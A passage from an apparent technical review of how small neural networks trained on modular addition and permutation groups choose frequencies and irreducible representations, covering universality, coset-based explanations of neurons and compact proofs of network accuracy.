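Nothing about addition singles out frequency 14, but a neuron that keeps only one frequency must still end with a particular one. The symmetry constrains only the probability of each frequency. Suppose we rename the hours of the 113-hour clock so that hour 2x becomes hour x. The addition table stays the same, since 2a + 2b = 2c exactly when a + b = c, but a wave of frequency 14 becomes a wave of frequency 28. If some starting weights lead a neuron to frequency 14, the renamed weights lead it to frequency 28. A random start is equally likely to produce either set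 of weights, so the neuron is equally likely to end with either frequency.

Because 113 is prime, some renaming of this kind turns any given frequency into any other, so each of the 56 frequencies must appear equally often over many seeds. This argument requires only that the random start, the choice of training pairs and the training rule treat all hours alike. It does not depend on the energy or require a wide network. If a transformer always ended with five frequencies under these conditions, each frequency would appear in 5/56, or about 9%, of runs. The symmetry does not determine which frequencies appear in a given run or how many.

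Renaming is more limited on other clocks. On a 15-hour clock, for example, it cannot turn frequency 1, which is faithful, into frequency 3, which is not. Yet when He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on this clock, the seven frequencies received nearly equal shares. The shares are nearly equal here because every frequency appears in the energy in the same way. Clocks with an even number of hours have an extra wave, which flips sign at every hour and is self-conjugate. The equal-shares theorem does not cover these clocks, although some neurons learned this wave in an experiment on a 30-hour clock.

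### Unequal shares on S4

Renaming cannot change the dimension of an irrep, so it cannot make irreps of different dimensions equally common. The group S4, which consists of the 24 shuffles of four objects, has four nontrivial irreps, of dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 3. To see which ones training might select, we can compare the highest energy a neuron can reach in each irrep with the irrep's average size in the random starting weights. He and colleagues measure this size as the sum of the squared entries of the coefficient matrix.

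| Irrep of S4 | Dimension | Highest possible energy (sign = 1) | Average squared starting size (sign = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Three-dimensional, first | 3 | 0.58 | 3 |
| Three-dimensional, second | 3 | 0.58 | 3 |

An irrep's highest possible energy falls with the square root of its dimension, so if every neuron reached the highest energy available, all of them would carry the sign irrep. In a wide network, however, He and colleagues found that the share of neurons carrying an irrep rises with its dimension. The energy has a local peak for every nontrivial irrep, and training takes each neuron to a peak near its starting point, even if a higher one exists elsewhere. Larger irreps have more coefficients, so they usually make up more of the random starting weights.

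A network in which every neuron carried the sign irrep would also fail at the task, because that irrep is not faithful. The energy does not reflect this failure because it compares the correct answer with the average answer. The proof in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* has the same problem. If all wrong answers count equally, only the sign irrep gives the highest lead, so the proof must weight wrong answers differently to make the other irreps equally good.

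Larger irreps have a larger starting size, which explains why the shares rise with dimension but not their exact values. For S4, the rule that a neuron ends up using the irrep with the largest starting size has been observed in experiments but not proved. A neuron's matrices also end training with rank one, so much of its starting size in a large irrep disappears, and the total starting size may be only a rough guide to which irrep it ends up using.

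### Frequencies learned one after another

The energy argument treats neurons as independent, which is accurate only while the scores are close to zero. Once the network has learned something, the remaining error changes, which changes what the other neurons learn. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analyse this later stage for two-layer networks that start with very small weights and train to minimise the squared error between the output and its target.

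In their version of modular addition, the input for hour a is a fixed list of numbers, called the template, rotated by a places. The network has to output the same template rotated by a + b places. Learning then proceeds in repeated rounds:

1. While their weights are tiny, the neurons turn towards the frequency that is strongest in the remaining error.
2. A group of neurons at this frequency grows large enough to affect the output.
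3. These neurons remove the frequency from the error, and the loss drops sharply.
4. The remaining neurons turn towards the next strongest frequency.

The network therefore learns frequencies in order of their strength in the template. Kunin and colleagues tested this on a 20-hour clock, using a template made of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The 18 neurons learned the frequencies in that order. By the paper's formula, learning the three frequencies removes about 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial error, respectively. Other things being equal, a frequency half as strong takes about eight times as long to appear, because the force that makes a neuron grow depends on the cube of the strength.

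The theory predicts that a network with at least three neurons for each hour will learn every frequency in the template if training continues for long enough. If training stops early, the network will have learned only the strongest ones. The usual input for modular addition is a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which contains all frequencies at equal strength. Small differences in the starting weights then determine the order in which the network learns them.

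Training on squared error also makes the network more likely to learn the full set of frequencies. On the 113-hour clock with the usual input, each frequency accounts for 1/56 of the initial error. A network that has learned five frequencies can get every sum right, but 91% of the squared error remains, so learning more frequencies would still reduce the loss substantially. The cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability of the correct answer, can become very small with only five frequencies, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

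Kunin and colleagues did not prove in general that real training follows these rounds, although their simulations of modular addition closely matched gradient descent. They also note that loss curves often have no visible steps and that the theory covers only two-layer networks. In 2026, Marchetti and colleagues applied the same method to sequential group composition, in which a network combines a sequence of group elements. According to He and colleagues, that work focuses on how the network learns irreps step by step.

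### A logarithmic number of frequencies

He and colleagues trained a network on a 23-hour clock, and it used all 11 frequencies. The theorem of McCracken and colleagues suggests a much smaller set, because the number of frequencies needed grows logarithmically with the size of the clock. For a 23-hour clock, their formula gives four frequencies, which have at least a 90% chance of producing a lead above 0.4.

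These results are compatible because the theorem concerns how many frequencies are enough. Training stops near that number only if the drawbacks of adding another frequency outweigh the benefits. In a network whose neurons learn their frequencies independently, extra neurons add frequencies even when the network no longer needs them. In a transformer, all the neurons depend on the same embedding, so they cannot use a frequency that the embedding lacks. This may be one reason Nanda and colleagues found only five frequencies. Their strong weight decay may be another, since it can penalize large neurons less than many small ones.

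The existing theories explain little about how weight decay affects the number of frequencies a network uses. The modular-addition paper by He and colleagues also studies networks trained on only part of the addition table. These networks first memorise their training pairs, and weight decay then removes leftover frequencies from their neurons. This explains how each neuron ends up with a single frequency, but not how many different frequencies remain across the network.

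### The open problem

Levine turns this gap into a precise question. For a given finite group, a network with one hidden layer of fixed width starts with random Gaussian weights and is trained on the cross-entropy loss with weight decay. The irreps that appear in the trained network's outputs form a random subset of the group's irreps. Levine asks for the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay.

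The known theorems cover only special cases. The equal-shares result of He and colleagues needs an Abelian group, unlimited neurons and no weight decay. The full-set result in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* needs a vanishing penalty of a particular form, and it describes the best network rather than the one training finds. For a prime clock, subsets of frequencies related by renaming the hours are equally likely, so the main unknown is how many frequencies appear. For S4 and S5, even the relative odds of different irreps are unknown.

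Levine treats this as a safety problem because networks that fit the training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm training selected. Chughtai and colleagues recorded which irreps their networks learned, including over 50 seeds on S5, and Levine says a theorem would have to explain the data in their tables.

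## Experiments on networks trained to multiply group elements

Such a theorem would have to explain data from small networks trained on groups whose irreps are all known. Researchers can count the permitted features of these networks exactly, measure which are present, and remove some to find out which the network uses.

### Five frequencies out of 56

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on 30% of the addition table, making 40,000 passes over that data with strong weight decay. The transformer takes three symbols as input, a, b and an equals sign, and produces its scores at the equals sign. It turns each symbol into 128 numbers, moves information between the symbols with a single attention layer, and sends the result through 512 ReLU neurons.

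They identified the key frequencies from the weights that connect the neurons to the 113 scores. Waves of only five frequencies reproduce those weights with an error below 0.55% of their size. Individual neurons are also specialised, with a single key frequency explaining more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512.

To test which frequencies the network uses, Nanda and colleagues split the scores into frequencies and set one at a time to zero. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. In a stricter test, they removed everything except the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When they instead removed from the neurons' output the ten directions that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same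 probability.

Four more transformers, trained from different seeds, relied on three or four frequencies each. The five runs have 20 key frequencies in total, 17 of them distinct. If each run had drawn its frequencies at random, we would expect 17.4 distinct ones, so these runs provide no evidence that some frequencies are more likely to be learned than others.

### Two irreps out of six on S5

Chughtai and colleagues used a simpler network for their main experiment on S5. It represents each element as 256 numbers, with separate tables for the left and right inputs, followed by 128 ReLU neurons and a layer that scores the 120 possible answers. They trained it on 40% of the multiplication table for 250,000 passes, again with strong weight decay.

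If the network follows the trace algorithm, its scores should be a sum of traces. For each irrep, the researchers computed the similarity between the network's scores and that irrep's traces, where 1 means proportional and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the other four. Traces of different irreps are orthogonal, so the squares of these similarities can be added, and the two irreps together explain about 85% of the variance in the scores.

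The embeddings are even more concentrated. The standard irrep accounts for 93% of their variance and the sign irrep for 7%, compared with 13.3% and 0.8% by chance. The other four nontrivial irreps account for almost none of the variance, though they would account for 85% in an untrained embedding. The network therefore uses two of the six nontrivial irreps, which together span only 17 of the 120 dimensions.

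Removing the standard irrep from the scores raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.23, above the 4.79 that random guessing would give. Removing the sign irrep raised the loss only to 0.0006, a 250-fold increase. The network still gave the correct answer a probability of about 99.9%, so an accuracy test would probably not have detected the change.

The sign irrep cannot solve the task alone, but it helps separate the correct answer from the wrong answers that the standard irrep scores highest. These are the ten answers one swap away from the correct one, and the standard irrep gives them 2 and the correct answer 4. The sign irrep gives the correct answer +1 and those ten answers −1. If the network gives the sign irrep at least half the weight of the standard irrep, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 2 to 3. The measured similarities imply that the sign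 irrep has about two thirds of the standard irrep's weight.

### Features that are present but unused

Of this network's 128 neurons, seven carry only the sign irrep, 119 carry only the standard irrep, and two never switch on. Chughtai and colleagues split the output of the standard-irrep neurons into one part that depends only on the left input, one that depends only on the right input, one that depends on the product, and a remainder. They then removed these parts and measured the loss, which had been 0.0000024 before the removal.

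| Part of the standard neurons' output | Share of variance | Loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Left input, ρ(a) | 39.6% | unchanged |
| Right input, ρ(b) | 37.1% | unchanged |
| Product, ρ(ab) | 11.3% | 7.55 |
| Remainder | 12.1% | unchanged |

The two inputs together account for 77% of the variance, but this variance has no effect on the answer. The network fails without the product, which accounts for the smallest share of the variance.

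The sign neurons show where the unused parts come from. When s and t are each +1 or −1,

ReLU(s + t) = (1 + s + t + st) / 2

The constant term does not vary, so s, t and st each account for a third of the variance. Chughtai and colleagues measured these same shares in these neurons. A ReLU neuron cannot produce the product st without also producing s and t. The s and t terms cancel only when the next layer combines four such neurons.

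The network doesn't use the inputs in the neurons' output, but only there. It needs them in the embedding, one step earlier, to compute the product. A claim that a network does or doesn't use a feature therefore has to specify a layer.

### Fifty seeds on S5

Chughtai and colleagues trained the same kind of network from 50 seeds to see how much the choice of irreps depends on the random initialization. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The other four-dimensional irrep (standard times sign) and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared, although it has the largest block. Networks most often ended with two irreps, usually sign and standard, but some ended with more.

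The researchers expected networks to learn simple irreps, so they predicted that networks trained on S5 would use only one or both of the four-dimensional irreps, which are its smallest faithful ones. But many networks learned a five-dimensional irrep. Networks also learned the standard irrep more often than standard times sign, even though standard times sign performs better for the same size of weights. Used alone, standard times sign gives the correct answer a score of 4 and the best wrong answer a score of 1, a lead of 3, compared with 2 for the standard irrep. However, the sign irrep usually appears first in training, and adding it to the standard irrep also gives a lead of 3. This removes most of the advantage of standard times sign and may partly explain why it is less common.

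The six-dimensional irrep would also solve the task, giving the correct answer a score of 6 and the highest-scoring wrong answer a score of 1. The networks may not have learned it because it requires too many neurons. The construction in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* needs 432 squaring neurons for this irrep, and these networks have only 128 ReLU neurons. But the same construction needs 250 neurons for a five-dimensional irrep, and the networks did learn those, so the construction's neuron count can't be a strict limit. In the wide networks that He and colleagues trained on S4, by contrast, larger irreps took a larger share of the neurons.

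### Seven groups and two architectures

Chughtai and colleagues ran these experiments to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features when trained on similar tasks. They distinguish strong universality, in which all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and internal mechanisms, from weak universality, in which the networks share underlying principles but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features. For groups, weak universality means that every network uses irreps from the permitted list and combines them in the same way. Strong universality would also require every network to use the same irreps.

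The experiments used seven groups: the integers under addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides (D59 and D61), the permutations of five and six objects (S5 and S6), and the 60 even permutations of five objects (A5). Four networks with one hidden layer and four transformers were trained on each group.

The choice of irreps varied with the random seed. All four transformers trained on S5 used the sign irrep, but two used it alongside standard and two alongside standard times sign. On addition modulo 113, the networks with one hidden layer had between 10 and 15 key frequencies, while the transformers had three or four. Transformers generally used fewer irreps, even though they had four times as many neurons. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that weak but not strong universality holds for these tasks, so studying a single network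 is not enough to learn how networks in general solve a task. From their main S5 network alone, for instance, they would have found only two of the possible irreps.

How loose the bound is depends heavily on the group. One of the networks on A5 had all four nontrivial irreps, so the permitted list described it exactly. At the other extreme, one transformer on S6 used only one of the ten nontrivial irreps, a five-dimensional one that accounts for 25 of the 719 nontrivial dimensions, or 3.5%. No network on S6 relied on an irrep with more than five dimensions, though the larger ones, with nine, ten and sixteen dimensions, account for 86% of the space.

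All four transformers trained on S6 used the same five-dimensional irrep, 5d-b, but four seeds are too few to establish a preference. Like the integers modulo a prime, S6 has a renaming of its elements that exchanges irreps. This renaming swaps 5d-b with either the standard irrep or standard times sign, so the two swapped irreps must be equally likely when the starting weights and training pairs are random. The agreement among the four transformers must therefore be due to luck or to the particular training pairs.

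The counts also depend on how Chughtai and colleagues define a key irrep, which is one whose similarity to the scores exceeds 0.005. This is about six times what random scores would produce, but a similarity of 0.005 corresponds to only 0.0025% of the variance. For S5 the threshold hardly matters, because the main network's similarities were either above 0.5 or zero. On the clocks it probably matters a lot. One network on the 118-hour clock has these twelve key frequencies, in the order in which it learned them:

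31, 49, 1, 12, 22, 45, 2, 20, 24, 28, 44, 56

The last six frequencies are doubles of the first six. (Doubling 31 gives 62, which is equivalent to 118 − 62 = 56.) Most of the late frequencies in the other one-hidden-layer networks on the two clocks are also doubles. ReLU neurons produce doubles automatically, because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds a wave of twice the frequency. This network may therefore have learned six frequencies, each counted twice because the threshold is low.

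Removing key irreps one at a time could show whether a network uses each of them, but outside the main S5 network the researchers removed or kept them only as a set. Removing the whole set from the neurons always pushed the loss above the level of random guessing, so every network needed at least part of its set. Keeping only the set's product terms worked well on S5, S6 and A5, but less well on modular addition. The average loss rose from 0.0000003 to 0.02 in the transformers trained on addition mod 113, and the loss rose to 1.01 in one transformer trained on addition mod 118. Those networks must have used something besides the product terms of their key frequencies.

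The evidence that all the networks follow the trace algorithm also varies in strength. The traces of the key irreps explain more than 90% of the variance in the scores on the clocks, but between 25% and 85% on the other groups. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the unexplained variance to ReLU neurons multiplying matrices imperfectly. Other researchers have since explained such networks with cosets (shifted copies of a subgroup) instead of matrix products. Under either explanation, the removal tests show that the networks depend on their key irreps.

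### How the learning rule changes the number of frequencies

The experiments so far used much the same training procedure. Sager and colleagues varied the procedure and kept the task fixed. They trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the output of the whole previous layer, on 60% of the addition table of a 31-hour clock, which has 15 frequencies. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

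The researchers ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, kept only the strongest few, and measured accuracy on unseen sums. As a control, they kept the same number of randomly chosen frequencies and averaged the results over 20 draws for each network. They did this for five seeds under a standard learning rule and five under the modified rule that equalises the learning signal across neurons.

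| Frequencies kept, out of 15 | Standard rule, strongest | Standard rule, random | Equalised rule, strongest | Equalised rule, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57% | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 69% | 43% |
| 8 | 97% | 58% | 86% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 93% | 80% |
| 12 | 100% | 90% | 96% | 92% |

Removing frequencies supported the same conclusion. A network trained with the standard rule got 19% of unseen sums right after its six strongest frequencies were removed, compared with 62% after six random ones were. Under the equalised rule, the figures were 46% and 71%. Removing the strongest frequencies reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in every seed, so the size of a feature was a good guide to its use in these networks, unlike for neurons in the S5 network.

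Accuracy rises gradually as more frequencies are kept, so counting the frequencies a network uses requires a cut-off, which Sager and colleagues set at 95% of full accuracy. Networks trained with the standard learning rule needed 6.7 frequencies on average to reach it. Networks trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the output towards the right answer and each layer learns from the correction, needed 9.3. Changing only the learning rule can therefore raise the number of frequencies a network relies on by about 40% on the same task.

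Equalising the learning signal made the network as a whole less sparse, but it also made individual neurons more specialised. The share of a neuron's input weights at its strongest frequency, measured by squared size, rose from 67% to 88% on average.

### Features that change while the training loss stays flat

Counts also depend on when researchers take them, because the features may still be changing after the loss has levelled off. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, on 80% of the addition table of a 31-hour clock. They fixed a window in advance, from update 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout the window, every network got all its training pairs right, and its training loss varied by less than 8%.

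During the same window, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the share of the hidden layer's variance that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. So the features changed a great deal while the training loss stayed almost flat. The update rules Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose help make this possible, because each step has a fixed length even when the gradient is tiny. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

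The networks' hidden layers also contained sufficient information for the task at least 3,000 updates before the networks' own output weights made good use of it. At intervals, the researchers fitted a new set of output weights to the hidden layer, using only the training pairs, without installing these weights in the network. By update 6,500, the new weights got 90% of unseen pairs right. The networks' own outputs reached 90% only between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

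### Why some networks use a few irreps and others all of them

The table lists the counts from these experiments and the full set that He and colleagues found on the 23-hour clock. Only some of the counts come from removing features, so the last column names the test used for each.

| Source | Group | Permitted irreps | Counted in fully connected networks | Counted in transformers | Training | Test |
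|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | 113-hour clock | 56 | – | 3–5 | 30% of table, strong weight decay | Removing the key frequencies, and keeping only them |
| Chughtai and colleagues | 113-hour clock | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 40% of table, strong weight decay | Similarity above 0.005, then removal as a set |
| same | 118-hour clock | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 | same | same |
| same | D59 | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 | same | same |
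| same | D61 | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 | same | same |
| same | S5 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 | same | same, and one by one in the main network |
| same | S6 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 | same | Similarity above 0.005, then removal as a set |
| same | A5 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 | same | same |
| Sager and colleagues | 31-hour clock | 15 | 6.7 or 9.3, depending on learning rule | – | 60% of table, weight decay | Strongest frequencies needed for 95% of full accuracy |
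| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | 31-hour clock | 15 | 15 | – | Weight decay, fixed-length steps | Signal on unseen pairs, read with new output weights |
| same | 113-hour clock | 56 | – | 7–13, halfway to full accuracy | 20% of table, weight decay, fixed-length steps | same |
| He and colleagues | 23-hour clock | 11 | 11 | – | Complete table | Frequency of each neuron |

The small and full counts of frequencies are compatible, partly because they measure different things. In the count by He and colleagues, a frequency was included if any neuron carried it. Nanda and colleagues counted a frequency if removing it raised the loss. The two counts can differ widely because a neuron may have almost no effect on the output. In the networks that Sager and colleagues trained with the standard rule, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights below a tenth of the average. A frequency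 carried only by such neurons would appear in the first count but probably not in the second.

The networks also differed in how many neurons they had per frequency. Those of He and colleagues had 512 neurons for 11 frequencies, or about 47 each. The one-hidden-layer networks of Chughtai and colleagues had 128 neurons for the 56 frequencies of the 113-hour clock, or about two each. But width does not explain all the differences between networks. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons on S5, it had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned, and their transformers used fewer irreps with 512 neurons than the one-hidden-layer networks did with 128.

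The networks also differed in how much of the table they were trained on. Networks trained on only 30% or 40% of it first memorise their training pairs. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, transformers never got past memorisation without weight decay or a similar constraint. But weight decay does not always produce a small set of frequencies. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's one-hidden-layer networks were trained with weight decay and had a usable signal at every frequency.

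The type of network also seems to matter. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a transformer on a 113-hour clock with the same kind of updates, and halfway to full accuracy it had a usable signal at only 7 to 13 of the 56 frequencies. They connect the two outcomes to the full-set theorem for the largest margin and to the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. But their transformer was also trained on a much smaller share of the table than their main one-hidden-layer networks. Most comparisons between these studies change several conditions at once, so nobody can yet say how much each one contributes.

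The transformer's remaining frequencies held memorised answers. In one run that the researchers examined closely, output weights fitted to the frequencies outside the strongest eight explained 38% of the variance on the training pairs, but did worse than predicting the average on unseen pairs. When the researchers deleted these frequencies from the transformer's scores, it reached half of full accuracy on unseen pairs several hundred updates earlier. A count of frequencies based on the training pairs alone would have included them.

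## Two explanations of the same group-multiplication networks

When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard irrep from their S5 network, the network failed, so it uses that irrep, though the test does not show how. They concluded that such networks multiply matrices and take traces. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same design on the same task and also found weights concentrated on a few irreps. But they concluded that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets and do not multiply matrices, except in the case of the sign irrep.

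### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, so combining two members or undoing one always gives a member of the subset. The 24 shuffles in S5 that leave object 1 in place 1 form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row still leaves object 1 there. The 60 even shuffles form another subgroup.

A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. If we take the 24 shuffles that leave object 1 in place and follow each with a swap of places 1 and 2, we get the 24 shuffles that send object 1 to place 2. Swapping place 1 with place 3, 4 or 5 instead gives three more cosets, so the 120 shuffles divide into five cosets of 24. The even shuffles have only two cosets, the even shuffles themselves and the odd ones.

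Order matters here too. If we do the swap first and then the subgroup's shuffles, we get the 24 shuffles that bring object 2 to place 1. The subgroup therefore divides S5 in two ways, by where object 1 ends up (its left cosets) and by which object ends up in place 1 (its right cosets).

### Why a coset detector looks like an irrep

The yes/no question "does this shuffle send object 1 to place 2?" defines a function on S5 that is 1 for 24 shuffles and 0 for the other 96. The function is also the entry in row 2, column 1 of the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges five objects. Those matrices split into the trivial irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep, so the function has components only in those two. Its trivial component is its average, 0.2, and the rest lies entirely in the standard irrep's block.

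A neuron that detects this coset would therefore have 100% of its variance in the standard block, compared with 13.3% by chance. A spectral test would not distinguish it from a neuron that helps multiply the standard irrep's 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the standard irrep would disable both neurons.

Looking at more neurons doesn't help decide between the two explanations. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of object and place, and their answers together span exactly the trivial and standard blocks. A network can therefore compute the same functions from the 25 answers as from the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices.

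The two kinds of neuron do differ in their raw values. A function in the standard block can take a different value on each of the 120 shuffles, while a function that is constant on these cosets takes at most five values.

### How coset neurons combine two shuffles

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. In one neuron, the inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup with 20 elements. They then compared every neuron with every subgroup, 156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6, and measured how much the neuron's values varied within cosets. More than 99.2% of the neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup by this measure, most of them almost perfectly. The most common type of subgroup was one that leaves one object in place.

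To see how such a neuron works, let ab mean doing shuffle b first and then a. The product ab sends object 1 to place 2 exactly when b sends object 1 to some place and a moves whatever is in that place to place 2. A neuron can check for this match with one addition. In a worked example adapted from Stander and colleagues, places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4:

1. From a, the neuron receives the value of the place whose contents a moves to place 2.
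2. From b, it receives minus the value of the place to which b sends object 1.
3. It adds the two. The sum is zero if the places match and nonzero otherwise.

For instance, if b sends object 1 to place 4 and a moves the contents of place 4 to place 2, the neuron adds −2 and 2.

The neuron then applies ReLU, so it is active only if the sum is positive. Of the 25 equally likely combinations of places, 10 give a positive sum, 10 give a negative sum, and 5 give zero, which is a match. If the neuron is active, ab does not send object 1 to place 2, but if it is silent, the chance of a match is one in three. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active in the 10 cases where the first neuron's sum is negative, so both are silent only when there is a match.

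The output weights of these neurons favour answers that do not send object 1 to place 2. 25 such answers specify where every object goes, which identifies the product.

### What the interventions showed

Stander and colleagues tested whether the networks depend on coset neurons by first removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. They then changed the networks in ways whose effects the coset account predicts. For example, reversing the sign of one input should stop the values from cancelling.

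All the predictions came true, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, showed that this is weak evidence. They repeated the interventions on networks trained to add on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, the clock's only subgroups are the whole clock and the single turn that does nothing, so a network cannot use cosets there. The effects went in the same directions:

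| Change to the network | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | 53-hour clock: accuracy | 53-hour clock: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
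| Add noise with average 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with average −1 | 98% | 0.002 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had seemed the most telling of these tests, because the matrix account does not predict that it would lower the loss. Wu and colleagues explain the effect without cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

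Stander and colleagues also checked the matrix account against the weights, and several of its predictions failed. They found no table of irrep matrices in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the neurons, except for the sign irrep. The matrix account also doesn't explain why neurons take a few discrete values. Neurons that used the cosets of one subgroup, the ten symmetries of a pentagon, could fall in either of the two five-dimensional irreps, depending on the run. Under the matrix account, these would be different circuits, though they behave identically.

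Another of their comparisons is weaker evidence. Neurons that detect the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that detect cosets of matching subgroups, such as the subgroup that fixes object 1 and the one that fixes object 2, even though these neurons often share an irrep. But neurons that handle different entries of the same matrix would also have uncorrelated output weights.

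Stander and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. They found it hard to be sure of the mechanism even with a small network, a well-understood task and access to every possible input. Their interventions, for example, could not distinguish a coset network from one that has no cosets to use.

### A description that includes both accounts

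Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and found that in every one, each neuron used a single irrep and its values were constant on cosets. Neither account described how the neurons fit together.

Wu and colleagues explain the networks using sets of vectors that an irrep's matrices rearrange. For shuffles of five objects, the standard irrep is four-dimensional, and five evenly spaced vectors in that space stand for the objects. The matrix of a shuffle rearranges these vectors as the shuffle rearranges the objects. Other irreps have their own sets. They recovered such sets from the weights of trained networks, and the vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron for S4 and an icosahedron for A5.

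Each neuron combines two vectors p and q from such a set with a third vector u. For shuffles a and b and a candidate answer c, its weights are, up to scaling:

- left input: p · ρ(a)u
- right input: −u · ρ(b)q
- output: −p · ρ(c)q

In the worked example, p stands for place 2, q stands for object 1, and u gives the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. These weights also have the rank-one form that He and colleagues derived for squaring neurons.

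A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair p and q. All of them share the same u, which lets the circuit identify the correct answer even though single neurons are ambiguous. Suppose that each active neuron lowers the score of every candidate that includes that neuron's placement, such as object 1 in place 2. Each candidate includes five placements, so five neurons can lower its score. For the correct answer, all five inputs are zero and the score stays at zero. For a wrong answer, some inputs are nonzero, but the five still add up to zero because the value of each place enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At least one input must therefore be positive, and its neuron lowers the score. With the values above, every wrong answer scores at least 2 below the correct one, so 25 neurons are enough.

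Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have this vector form exactly when they are both built from one irrep and constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The trace in the standard irrep uses one irrep but isn't constant on cosets, since only the shuffle that does nothing reaches its maximum. Conversely, a function that detects the subgroup of even shuffles leaving object 5 in place is constant on that subgroup's cosets, but 44% of its variance is in the standard irrep, 44% in standard times sign and 11% in the sign irrep. Stander and colleagues had noticed that coset neurons nevertheless use only one irrep, but had no explanation.

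The vectors also help to explain which irreps the S5 networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so its size depends on the smallest set of vectors that the irrep rearranges:

| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 |
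| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The standard-times-sign irrep has the same dimension as the standard irrep but needs four times as many neurons, which could explain why networks learn it less often. The six-dimensional irrep, which no network learned in any of the 50 seeds, is the only one whose complete circuit would not fit in 128 neurons.

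### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

An explanation of a network should make it easier to predict what the network will do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns this idea into a test and applies it to small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A good explanation lets the program guarantee a high accuracy in less time than it takes to check every input.

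For networks on S5, checking every input means computing 120 scores for each of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The program of Wu and colleagues takes a shorter route:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the lead of the correct answer in the idealised network. Thanks to the shared vector u, this lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so one pair is enough.
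3. For each pair, it computes a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, using the differences between their weights.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

This took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to check every input. Neither time includes the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues automated that search, ran it several times for each network and kept the explanation that gave the best guarantee.

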